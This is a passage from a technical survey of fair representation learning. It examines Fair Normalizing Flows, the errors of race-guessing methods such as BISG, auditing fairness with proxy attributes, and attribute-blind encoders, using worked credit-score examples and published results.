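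| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 34.1% | 13.6% |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | −1 to 0 | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Above 2 | 1 | Above 0 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

To find the best adversary, we need the two latent densities. Write φ for the standard normal density. Any z between −1 and 1 can come from a score of z that stayed the same or from a score of z + 2 that lost 2 points, so

q₀(z) = φ(z) + φ(z + 2)

q₁(z) = φ(z − 2) + φ(z)

The second is larger whenever z is above 0. Below −1, everyone has kept their original score and group 0 is more common, while above 1, everyone has lost 2 points and group 1 is more common. The best adversary therefore guesses group 1 whenever z is above 0. Adding the second and fourth rows of the table shows that 36.4% of group 0 and 63.6% of group 1 are in this range. So Δ is 0.636 − 0.364 = 0.272, and the best adversary's balanced accuracy is 63.6%, compared with 50% when the lender knows the true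 attribute.

That is a big improvement on 84.1%, but it makes the decisions absurd. A bank that approves everyone with z above 0 accepts scores between 0 and 1, rejects scores between 1 and 2, and accepts scores above 2. An applicant whose score improves from 0.9 to 1.1 drops from z = 0.9 to z = −0.9. The errors also fall on the strongest 16% of group 0, who lose 2 points they should have kept, and the weakest 16% of group 1, who keep 2 points they should have lost.

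The lender could avoid the sharp cut-off by drawing each person's group at random, using the probability that someone with that score belongs to group 1. This hides group membership less well, because more of the guesses are wrong. With groups of equal size, Δ rises to 0.365.

Information from outside the record can work better. Suppose the lender guesses the group from applicants' names, and the guess is wrong for a share e of each group, regardless of their scores. The misclassified members of group 0 end up with a mean of −2 and those of group 1 with a mean of 2, while everyone else has a mean of 0. The statistical distance between those two misclassified clusters is 0.954, so

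Δ = 0.954 · e

| How the lender chooses the encoder | Δ | Best adversary |
|---|---|---|
| True attribute | 0 | 50% |
| Outside guess, wrong for 15.9% of each group | 0.151 | 57.6% |
| Guess from the score, also wrong for 15.9% | 0.272 | 63.6% |
| Random draw based on the score | 0.365 | 68.2% |
| Same encoder for everyone | 0.683 | 84.1% |

For other data, the increase in Δ from wrong guesses has a simple upper limit, because a wrong guess changes only that person's z. If the guesses are wrong for a share e₀ of group 0 and e₁ of group 1, Δ can exceed its value under the true attribute by at most e₀ + e₁. In the credit example, this limit is 0.317, not far above the actual 0.272. A producer could use the limit to extend FNF's certificate to guessed attributes, but would first need reliable limits on both error rates.

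### Why a single invertible map hides nothing

The first fallback fails for any data and any flow. Suppose the producer applies the same invertible map T to everyone, so that z = T(x). As before, Δ is the largest gap between the groups that any yes/no rule can produce.

1. Take any rule μ that an adversary might apply to z. Applying T first and then μ gives a rule on the original record x with the same answer for every person, and so the same gap.
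2. Take any rule ν on x. Applying T⁻¹ to z and then ν gives a rule on z with the same answers.
3. The rules on z and the rules on x therefore produce exactly the same set of gaps, so the largest gap is the same.

The mutual information between z and a doesn't change either. Since each z comes from exactly one x, z gives the same probability of belonging to group 1 as x does. For the credit scores, with groups of equal size, the mutual information is about 0.49 bits out of a possible 1 bit, both before and after any such map.

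Hiding the attribute therefore requires either knowing it, so that each group can get its own map, or using a map that discards information by giving different records the same z. Guessing the group from the score discards information, because scores of 0.5 and 2.5 both become 0.5. Such a map can even hide the group completely. If the lender replaces each score with its distance from 1, both groups have the same distribution, because their original distributions are mirror images around 1. But scores of 0 and 2 then look the same, which makes the result nearly useless for lending.

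*Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* acknowledges that FairNF can't remove information about the group because it is invertible, but argues that it still helps in practice by obscuring the difference between groups. As evidence, it reports that linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network recovered race less well from the transformed Compas data than from the original data. This result covers only those three models, and an adversary who knows the flows can still undo the transformation.

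The result also applies to the attribute-blind version of *AdapFair*, which uses one flow for all groups. This flow may equalise a particular classifier's scores across groups, because a classifier can give many different records the same score, but the transformed records contain as much information about the group as the originals.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

The most common way to guess race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how many people with a surname belong to each racial group with figures on where the members of each group live. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is proportional to

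P(r | s) · P(g | r)

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black. Suppose also that one of them lives in an area with 0.1% of the country's white population and 0.4% of its Black population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for white and 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012 for Black. Dividing the second product by the sum of both gives a 63% probability that the person is Black, compared with 30% from the surname alone. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

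The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives with the same surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption.

BISG began in health research, and financial regulators later adopted it for audits. Chen and colleagues report that its guesses supported a $98 million fine against a large auto lender. Colorado's draft insurance rules and a New York insurance circular also allow for such guesses. In these cases, the guesses are used to check past decisions. Chen and colleagues say that guessed groups may not be used to make the decisions, so more accurate guesses would not remove the legal obstacle to running FNF on guessed groups.

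*STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival model, gives BISG's overall error rate on Florida voters as 15.1%. An overall rate can hide large differences between groups, because most voters are white. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Their counts give these results for each true group:

| Stated race | Voters | Guessed correctly | Guessed white |
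|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |

Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of people guessed to be Black who really are. For encoding, the relevant figure is the share of Black voters whom the method identifies correctly, which is lower, at 65%. The other 35% would get the wrong encoder. Even if an FNF model aligned all the racial groups perfectly, guesses of this quality could leave a statistical distance of up to 0.09 + 0.35 = 0.44 between white and Black voters. An adversary's balanced accuracy could then be as high as 72%.

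The errors also vary with sex. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) covers more than 38 million voters in six southern states. BIFSG classified 64.8% of Asian men correctly but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference comes from marriage, since BIFSG tends to assign a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race to his group. In North Carolina, old voter files showed the surnames women had used before a change. Among Hispanic women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6%.

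*ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census surname lists with lists from a language model. When it estimated party registration by race, the new lists reduced bias for white and Black voters in both Florida and North Carolina. For Hispanic and Asian voters, they reduced bias in Florida but increased it in North Carolina.

### Measuring unfairness with guessed groups

A producer who lacks the sensitive attribute may still want to check whether decisions are fair. The obvious method, assigning each person to their most likely group and comparing approval rates, can give a very wrong answer, as Chen and colleagues show with a small example.

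Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. The high-income one has 70 applicants from group 0 and 30 from group 1, and the low-income one has the reverse. A lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other approves 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who knows only the addresses, and so assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group 0 and everyone in the low-income one to group 1, would measure a gap of 100 points.

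Chen and colleagues suggest using the probabilities directly. Each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group 0 and 0.3 of a member of group 1, and the reverse in the other neighbourhood. Here this gives exactly the right answer. It works whenever the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood, but can fail otherwise. In their second example, the lender approves 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the other:

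| Lending policy | True gap | Most likely group | Probabilities as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours group 1 within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

They then tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' stated race, guessing race from census tract alone. Assigning each applicant to the most likely group overstated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting by probability understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a group from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out of the comparison from 6.5% to 63%, and tended to make the overstatement worse.

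Xin and colleagues separate two sources of error, using average car insurance premiums in North Carolina. By stated race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. First, the people guessed to be Black include many white voters, and the people guessed to be white include many Black voters, which pulls the two averages together. This alone would shrink the measured gap to $1.71. Second, the errors depend on where people live, and so do premiums. A white voter in a mostly Black area, where insurance is expensive, is more likely to be counted as Black, and a Black voter in a mostly white area, where it is cheaper, is more likely to be counted as white. Together, the two sources of error raised the measured gap to $3.42.

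The second effect is probably weaker for real insurance customers. The study gives each voter the average premium for their postcode, age and sex, so the price depends on address much more than an individual quote would. But *STRATA* cites similar evidence from lending. In a study of small-business loans by Greenwald and colleagues, errors in guessed race biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

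*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) shows that guessing the sensitive attribute more accurately does not always improve measurements of bias. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number, so in some cases the best classifier for measuring bias is the one whose errors are most unevenly divided between the groups.

Dasanaike gives a formula for one such systematic error. Suppose a share m of the women in a racial group have the surname of a husband from another group. Let w₁ be the average probability that BISG gives these women of belonging to their own group, w₂ the same average for the other women in the group, and d the difference between the other women's average outcome and theirs. Leaving aside women from other groups who are wrongly included, the estimate for the group's women is off by

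m(1 − m)(w₂ − w₁) · d / [m·w₁ + (1 − m)·w₂]

In the six states, m is 13.1% for Asian women. If w₁ were 0.15, w₂ were 0.65 and the approval rates of the two kinds of women differed by 10 points, the error would be about 1 point. This is small compared with the other errors in this section, but it grows with d and doesn't shrink with more data. In voting data, where women who marry outside their group differ politically from those who don't, a standard correction method nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters.

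Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that many common measures of disparity generally can't be determined from proxies, whatever the method of calculation. Suppose a neighbourhood has 50 applicants from each group, and a lender approves 50 of the 100. If the auditor knows nothing else, the approved applicants could all be from group 0, all from group 1, or any mixture, so the gap in approval rates could be anywhere from −100 to 100 percentage points. More informative proxies narrow this range but rarely reduce it to a single number, so an audit should report the whole range.

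### Correcting unfairness with guessed groups

Wrong guesses about a sensitive attribute do more harm when a system acts on them. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested a ranking algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its search of job candidates. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group gets at least as many of the top places as its share of all candidates implies, rounded down to a whole number. If half the candidates are women, the top ten must include at least five women. When gender is guessed, some of those five may be men, while women misclassified as men compete for the remaining places.

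Ghosh and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated data and three real datasets, using the error rates of five systems that guess race or gender from names, addresses or photographs. The resulting rankings were often much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the one based on true groups. In some cases, the correction disadvantaged a group that the original ranking had not. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed groups in such algorithms unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

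A producer might instead train the encoders on guessed groups from the start, so that training matches deployment. But a representation that hides the guessed group can still reveal the true one. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which the most accurate prediction that is fair for the guessed groups is unfair for the true ones.

The credit scores provide another example. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the lender again guesses group 1 for scores above 1, then replaces each score with its percentile within the guessed group. Both guessed groups now have the same distribution, so nobody can recover the guess from the percentile. An FNF certificate based on the guessed labels would give Δ = 0, and a producer who has only those labels would not notice that Δ is still 0.237 for the true groups. An adversary who guesses group 1 for anyone above the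 50th percentile would identify the true group with a balanced accuracy of 61.8%.

### People who withhold or misstate their group

Asking people directly avoids most of these errors, but some won't answer and others may not answer truthfully. In interviews for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), practitioners' most common worry about self-reported data was that it is often unreliable or incomplete. People often have little incentive to respond. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) adds that people from groups that have historically received worse service or been rejected more often may fear that their answer will count against them. The groups that most need protection may therefore be the least well represented in the data.

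Missing group labels are manageable in training if they are missing at random. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) considers the case where each person chooses whether to reveal their group. If that choice is unrelated to anything else, the learner can still use every record to improve accuracy, but the strength of the fairness guarantee depends on how many people reveal their group. If people with low scores are less likely to reveal it, the density estimates for FNF will describe only the people who did.

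At deployment, FNF needs some way to encode the people who don't answer. Suppose that 20% of each group withhold the attribute, regardless of their scores. The lender could treat them as a third group and train a separate flow for them. But this is a single invertible map for a mixture of both groups, so Δ among these people stays at 0.683. Over all applicants, it is

0.2 × 0.683 = 0.137

and the best adversary's balanced accuracy is 56.8%. This is tolerable only if the consumers can't find out who withheld the attribute. Anyone who can will guess those people's groups with 84.1% accuracy, so the people who most wanted to keep their group private would have the least protection.

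FNF can also give people a reason to lie. In the credit example, a member of group 1 with a score of 1.5 gets z = −0.5 by answering truthfully and z = 1.5 by claiming to belong to group 0. If the bank approves everyone with z above 0, it accepts half of the honest members of group 1 and 98% of those who lie. If 10% of group 1 lie, regardless of their scores, Δ rises only to 0.068, but if everyone in group 1 lies, it returns to 0.683, its value without the encoders. A lender can check an applicant's age against an identity document but usually has no comparable way to check race.

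## Which methods hide the attribute without needing it at deployment?

An encoder that doesn't know a person's group can hide it only by giving different records the same representation, because a single invertible map leaves the statistical distance Δ between the groups unchanged. Attribute-blind methods, which use the sensitive attribute in training but not at deployment, differ mainly in which information they discard. On the Adult census data, the most successful ones hide sex about as well as Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) against the adversaries tried so far, but most lack FNF's upper limit on what any adversary could recover. The main exception is FARE's decision tree, which certifies such a limit by counting the people in each leaf.

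### Translating everyone into one group

In its basic form, FairNF throws nothing away. It runs each record forwards through a flow f_all, which turns the whole population's distribution into a standard normal, and backwards through a flow f_p, which does the same for the pivot group:

x̂ = f_p⁻¹(f_all(x))

The result has the same features as the original record, and the calculation doesn't use the person's group. Each flow F minimises

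−log φ(F(x)) − log |det J(x)|

averaged over the records it is trained on, where φ is the standard normal density and J is the flow's Jacobian. Cerrato and co-authors also train a classifier on the translated records and send the gradient of its loss back through both flows.

In the credit score example, scores have mean 0 in group 0, mean 2 in group 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Suppose the groups are equally large and group 0 is the pivot. Its scores are already standard normal, so f_p can leave them alone. The other flow moves each score to the same percentile of a standard normal distribution as it has in the whole population:

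| Original score | Percentile among all applicants | Translated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average in group 0) | 26th | −0.64 |
| 1 | 50th | 0 |
| 2 (average in group 1) | 74th | 0.64 |

The applicants as a whole now look like group 0, but the two groups still differ from each other. Everyone keeps their place in the overall ranking, so a bank that approves translated scores above 0 accepts 16% of group 0 and 84% of group 1, the same as if it had approved original scores above 1. Perfect training would not help, because the two flows already match their target distributions.

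Although the chain can't remove group information, Cerrato and co-authors argue that it obscures it. Their evidence is the Compas test in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*, in which outside classifiers tried to recover race. The figures are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Outside classifier | Original records | Translated records |
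|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.595 | 0.546 |
| Random forest | 0.584 | 0.552 |
| Small neural network | 0.591 | 0.567 |

Race was already hard to recover from these features, so the test leaves little room for improvement. The neural network had the smallest drop, 0.024, which is not much larger than the variation between test splits (about 0.015).

### Deleting part of the code

The variant in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* uses an extra loss to train the first latent number, z₁, to predict the sensitive attribute. It sets z₁ to 0 for everyone before applying f_p⁻¹.

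The extra loss is necessary because a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the basic loss doesn't determine what ends up in z₁. Cerrato and co-authors tested this on two groups with two features each, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 1. On the original data, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is 76.0%. If z₁ is the first feature, deleting it leaves the second, and the best adversary still reaches 69.1%. If z₁ is the sum of the two features, deleting it leaves their difference, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the best adversary reaches only 50%. Their experiment measured mixing by how often a person's nearest neighbours came from the same group. Without the extra loss, deletion mixed the groups no better than the basic version did, but with the extra loss, the mixing was close to that of two identical groups.

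For a binary attribute, deleting one latent component, z₁, can in principle be enough to hide the group. This works if the latent distribution of the whole population is exactly standard normal, which makes its components independent, and if the probability of belonging to group 1 depends only on z₁. The other components then contain no information about the group. Training meets neither condition exactly, and the extra loss doesn't penalise group information that remains in the other components. This may be why a flow method of this kind leaked the attribute in the 2024 comparison by Cerrato and colleagues.

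Deleting the number also removes useful information. In the two-feature example, a lender that needs the sum of the features to predict repayment would be left with nothing useful. With a single feature, such as the credit score, everyone would get the same representation.

Cerrato and co-authors used the version with the extra loss in all their main experiments. Its classifiers had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on Compas, Adult and a bank marketing dataset. In tests with outside classifiers, however, the transformed records hid the attribute only slightly better than the originals, as measured by AUC. The good trade-off therefore applies to the classifier trained with the flows, and a consumer who builds another classifier can't rely on getting it.

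An advantage they claim over other encoders is that people can read the output, since it has the same features as the input. The difference x̂ − x, which they call a correction vector, shows what the method changed. They suggest that this might help meet the European Union's rules on explaining automated decisions. However, some of the corrections are hard to defend:

| Feature | Group averages before | Group averages after |
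|---|---|---|
| Prior offences (Compas) | 1.85 and 2.56 | 0.92 and 0.90 |
| LSAT score (law students) | 37.7 and 28.9 | 39.9 and 50.6 |
| Employment variation rate (bank marketing) | −1.1 and 0.2 | −11.8 and −2.6 |

The first row shows the desired result. In the second, the group with the lower average overtakes the other and ends up above 48, the highest possible LSAT score at the time. A reviewer could at least see this and reject the model, which would be much harder with an unlabelled latent code.

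In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020), Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues had already proposed deleting part of a flow's latent code. They train a single invertible network for all groups and split its output into a group part and a remainder. An adversary tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the remainder, and the network learns to stop it. Because the network is invertible, the information it removes from the remainder has to go into the group part. Setting the group part to zero and running the network backwards then produces a record or image without the group information.

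Unlike FairNF's extra loss, null-sampling directly penalises group information in the remainder. But it relies on adversarial training, so a stronger adversary than the one used in training might still find group information there. The group part also has to be large enough to hold all the group information, but not so large that useful information is discarded with it.

Both deletion methods still use a flow, so a producer could in principle recover a certificate like FNF's. Given density estimates for the two groups, the change-of-variables formula gives each group's density over the full code. Integrating over the deleted numbers gives each group's density over the remaining numbers, from which the producer can estimate Δ. If only one number is deleted, the integral is one-dimensional, and the producer can approximate it by running the flow backwards at perhaps a hundred values of z₁.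 This certificate would depend on the density estimates, as FNF's does, but encoding a new person wouldn't require their group.

### One flow in front of a fixed classifier

The attribute-blind version of *AdapFair* trains a single flow T for everyone in front of the existing classifier. The flow can equalise that classifier's scores by moving group information to a place where the classifier ignores it. Suppose each applicant has a credit score x₁ and a second feature x₂, which is unrelated to the credit score and has the same standard normal distribution in both groups. The classifier looks only at the first number in a record. One possible flow is

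T(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, −x₁)

The classifier now uses x₂ instead of the credit score, so both groups have the same distribution of scores and the same approval rate at every cut-off. But the record still contains the credit score with its sign reversed, so anyone who sees the whole record can guess the group with a balanced accuracy of 84.1%, as before. The producer could safely publish the classifier's scores but not the transformed records.

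If the credit score is the only feature, the flow can't move the group information into another feature, but it can still reduce the training loss by moving everyone's credit scores closer together. Suppose the classifier's score rises with the credit score and its cut-off corresponds to a credit score of 1. The flow T(x) = 1 + 0.01(x − 1) moves everyone very close to the cut-off, so the average distance between the groups' scores almost disappears. Everyone stays on the same side of the cut-off, so the bank still approves 16% of group 0 and 84% of group 1.

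Huang and colleagues tested the blind version under ordinary conditions on Crime and Law School, after the shifts between men and women and between two states, and with a classifier built for a different fairness criterion. In the third test, a classifier trained for equalized odds on Crime had a demographic parity distance of about 0.3, and both versions of the method reduced it without retraining the classifier. *AdapFair* reports low gaps with little loss of accuracy throughout, but shows these results only in plots, without exact figures. FNF, which has the advantage of using each person's group, did slightly better in one of the ordinary comparisons. None of the tests includes an adversary that attacks the transformed records.

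### Merging records with an ordinary encoder

An ordinary neural network can merge records freely, and sometimes this costs nothing. In the earlier example with four clusters, the label is 1 when both features have the same sign, and FNF hides the group by reversing both features for group 1. A blind encoder can hide it equally well by multiplying the two features:

z = x₁ · x₂

Reversing both signs doesn't change the product, so z has the same distribution in both groups, and the sign of z gives the label. The encoder loses only the distinction between a person at (3, 3) and one at (−3, −3), which this task doesn't require.

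Sinigaglia and colleagues train such an encoder with the characteristic-function penalty described earlier, which pulls every group towards a standard normal distribution. If the program draws k random values of t for each batch of training data, the total loss is

L_clf + α · Σₐ (1/k) Σⱼ |Cₐ(tⱼ) − e^(−‖tⱼ‖²/2)|²

where Cₐ is the characteristic function of group a in the batch and α sets the weight on fairness. The sensitive attribute is needed only to sort the batch into groups, so the producer can do without it once training ends.

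The comparison becomes unreliable when z contains many numbers. The characteristic function of a standard normal shrinks quickly as t moves away from zero, and a random t with many components is almost always far from zero. Suppose a group matches the target except that one of its latent numbers has mean 2 instead of 0, and the program draws t from a standard normal. The average penalty is about 0.56 if z is a single number, 0.004 if it has 10 and 0.00002 if it has 20. With 1,000 people per group, chance adds about 0.001, so it would hide this large difference in 20 dimensions. Sinigaglia and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and when they compared latent sizes of one, two and three, they found that the penalty was most effective with the smallest.

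Near t = 0, the characteristic function depends mainly on the mean and variance. This leads to their simpler method, which drops the random values of t and penalises each latent number in each group by

σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²

where μ and σ² are its mean and variance within the group. (One formula in the paper omits the square on μ, but the algorithm includes it.) The penalty is zero only if the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. For the original credit scores, it is 0 in group 0 and 4 in group 1.

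Equal group means are enough to prevent a logistic regression from recovering the group from z. The gradient of its loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the groups' means, so equal means make the gradient zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then optimal, and the fitted model predicts the same group probabilities for every z.

Sinigaglia and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that no logistic classifier can extract more than a limited amount of group information. For example, half of group 0 could be at z = −1 and half at z = +1, while group 1 follows a standard normal distribution. Both groups then have mean 0 and variance 1, so the penalty is zero and a logistic regression fitted to recover the group learns nothing. But a bank that approves everyone with z above −0.9 accepts 50% of group 0 and 82% of group 1, and a logistic regression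 fitted to some other label could easily have that cut-off. An adversary that checks whether z is exactly −1 or +1 would identify nearly everyone's group.

In practice, both versions did well on Adult. The adversary columns show balanced accuracy in recovering sex, and all figures are percentages:

| Method | Accuracy on income | Logistic regression adversary | Deep network adversary | Computed limit for any adversary |
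|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNF | 84.43 | – | 59.56 | 61.12 |
| Characteristic functions | 85.01 | 54.92 | 56.64 | none |
| Means and variances | 85.02 | 51.70 | 57.47 | none |

The simpler version did better against logistic regression, as its design suggests, and the full version did slightly better against deep networks. The 3-point advantage over FNF is weak evidence of better hiding, because FNF was tested against a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and the newer methods against one with four layers of 64. More importantly, 56.64% is only one network's result, and a better adversary might exceed even FNF's limit of 61.12%. Larger networks, with 128 and 256 neurons, did worse, which slightly eases that concern.

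Ordinary accuracy can hide leakage. In another comparison on Adult in the same paper, the adversary's ordinary accuracy against the characteristic-function method was 67.8%, barely above the 67.5% from always guessing the larger group. But a balanced accuracy of 56.64% implies that Δ is at least 0.13, so some classifier could still give men and women positive predictions at rates 13 percentage points apart. Three older methods leaked far more even by ordinary accuracy, at 77.6% to 88.8%.

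The method can also be used for tasks other than classification. With images of handwritten digits, Sinigaglia and colleagues treated the digit itself as the attribute to hide and trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from z and the digit. When they gave the decoder a different digit, the output was that digit with the original's slant. A similar decoder could produce something like FNF's counterparts, the matching records in the other group, but its reconstructions would be only approximate.

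### Penalising statistical dependence

Another option is to penalise any dependence between z and the sensitive attribute, without choosing a target distribution. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, do this with distance covariance, a measure that is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. For a binary attribute and two equally large groups, it reduces to

DC = ⅛ (2A − B₀ − B₁)

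where A is the average distance between a member of group 0 and a member of group 1, and B₀ and B₁ are the average distances between two members of the same group. If the groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and DC is zero. For the original credit scores, A is 2.10 and the other two are 1.13, so DC is 0.24.

Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times this quantity. An optional third term rewards dependence between z and the label, so that the encoder keeps information useful for prediction. The calculation uses only the distances between people in a batch, with no density estimates, adversary or random values of t. The method also works for continuous attributes, such as age in years, whereas FNF needs separate groups.

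Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee for classifiers that other people train later. If a classifier h gives each person a probability of approval, the gap between the groups' average probabilities is at most

M · √DC / (2π₀π₁)

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population and M measures how sharply h can change. When z is a single number, M² is the integral of the squared slope of h. Suppose the groups are equally large and training has reduced DC to 0.0025, so the limit is 0.1 · M. If the approval probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one unit of z, M is 1 and the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points. If it rises over a hundredth of a unit, M is 10 and the limit is 100 points, which is no limit at all. A strict cut-off has an infinite M. The guarantee therefore covers classifiers whose output changes gradually, and an adversary has no reason to use one.

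The producer would also have to know DC for the whole population. The paper bounds it theoretically, but the bound depends on unknown properties of the best possible encoder and assumes that training finds the best network in its class. A measurement, with a margin for sampling error, on people left out of the training data would be more useful.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on tabular data, text and photographs of faces, and it ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness. Most of the fairness gains remained when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, as a data consumer would. However, these experiments used a version that matches groups only among people with the same label. This can leave the attribute partly recoverable, so the results are not evidence that the method hides group membership from an adversary.

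### Which properties of FNF remain

| Method | What it discards | Exact inverse | Limit on every adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNF (needs the attribute) | Nothing, if the group is known | Yes | Yes, if the density estimates are right |
| FairNF, basic version | Nothing | Yes | No better than for the original data |
| FairNF with a deleted component | One latent number | No | Possible with density estimates, but untested |
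| Null-sampling | The group part of the code | No | Possible with density estimates, but harder to compute |
| AdapFair, blind version | Nothing in the records | Yes | No better than for the original data |
| Characteristic functions | Much of what the label doesn't require | No | None |
| Distance covariance | Much of what the label doesn't require | No | Only for classifiers that change gradually |
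| FARE | Everything except the leaf | No | Yes, from counts |

For a producer who wants to hide the attribute, losing the exact inverse matters less than losing the limit on adversaries.

The characteristic-function method could regain such a limit by borrowing FARE's approach, although Sinigaglia and colleagues relied on trained adversaries instead. If z is a single number, the producer can divide its range into ten bands, publish only each person's band, and count the people from each group in each band. With 10,000 people per group held back from training, standard inequalities show with 95% confidence that the true Δ between the groups' published bands is at most about 0.05 above the measured value. This bound holds for every adversary and requires no density estimates. The approach works only for very short representations, because ten latent numbers with ten bands each would make ten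 billion cells, nearly all of them empty.
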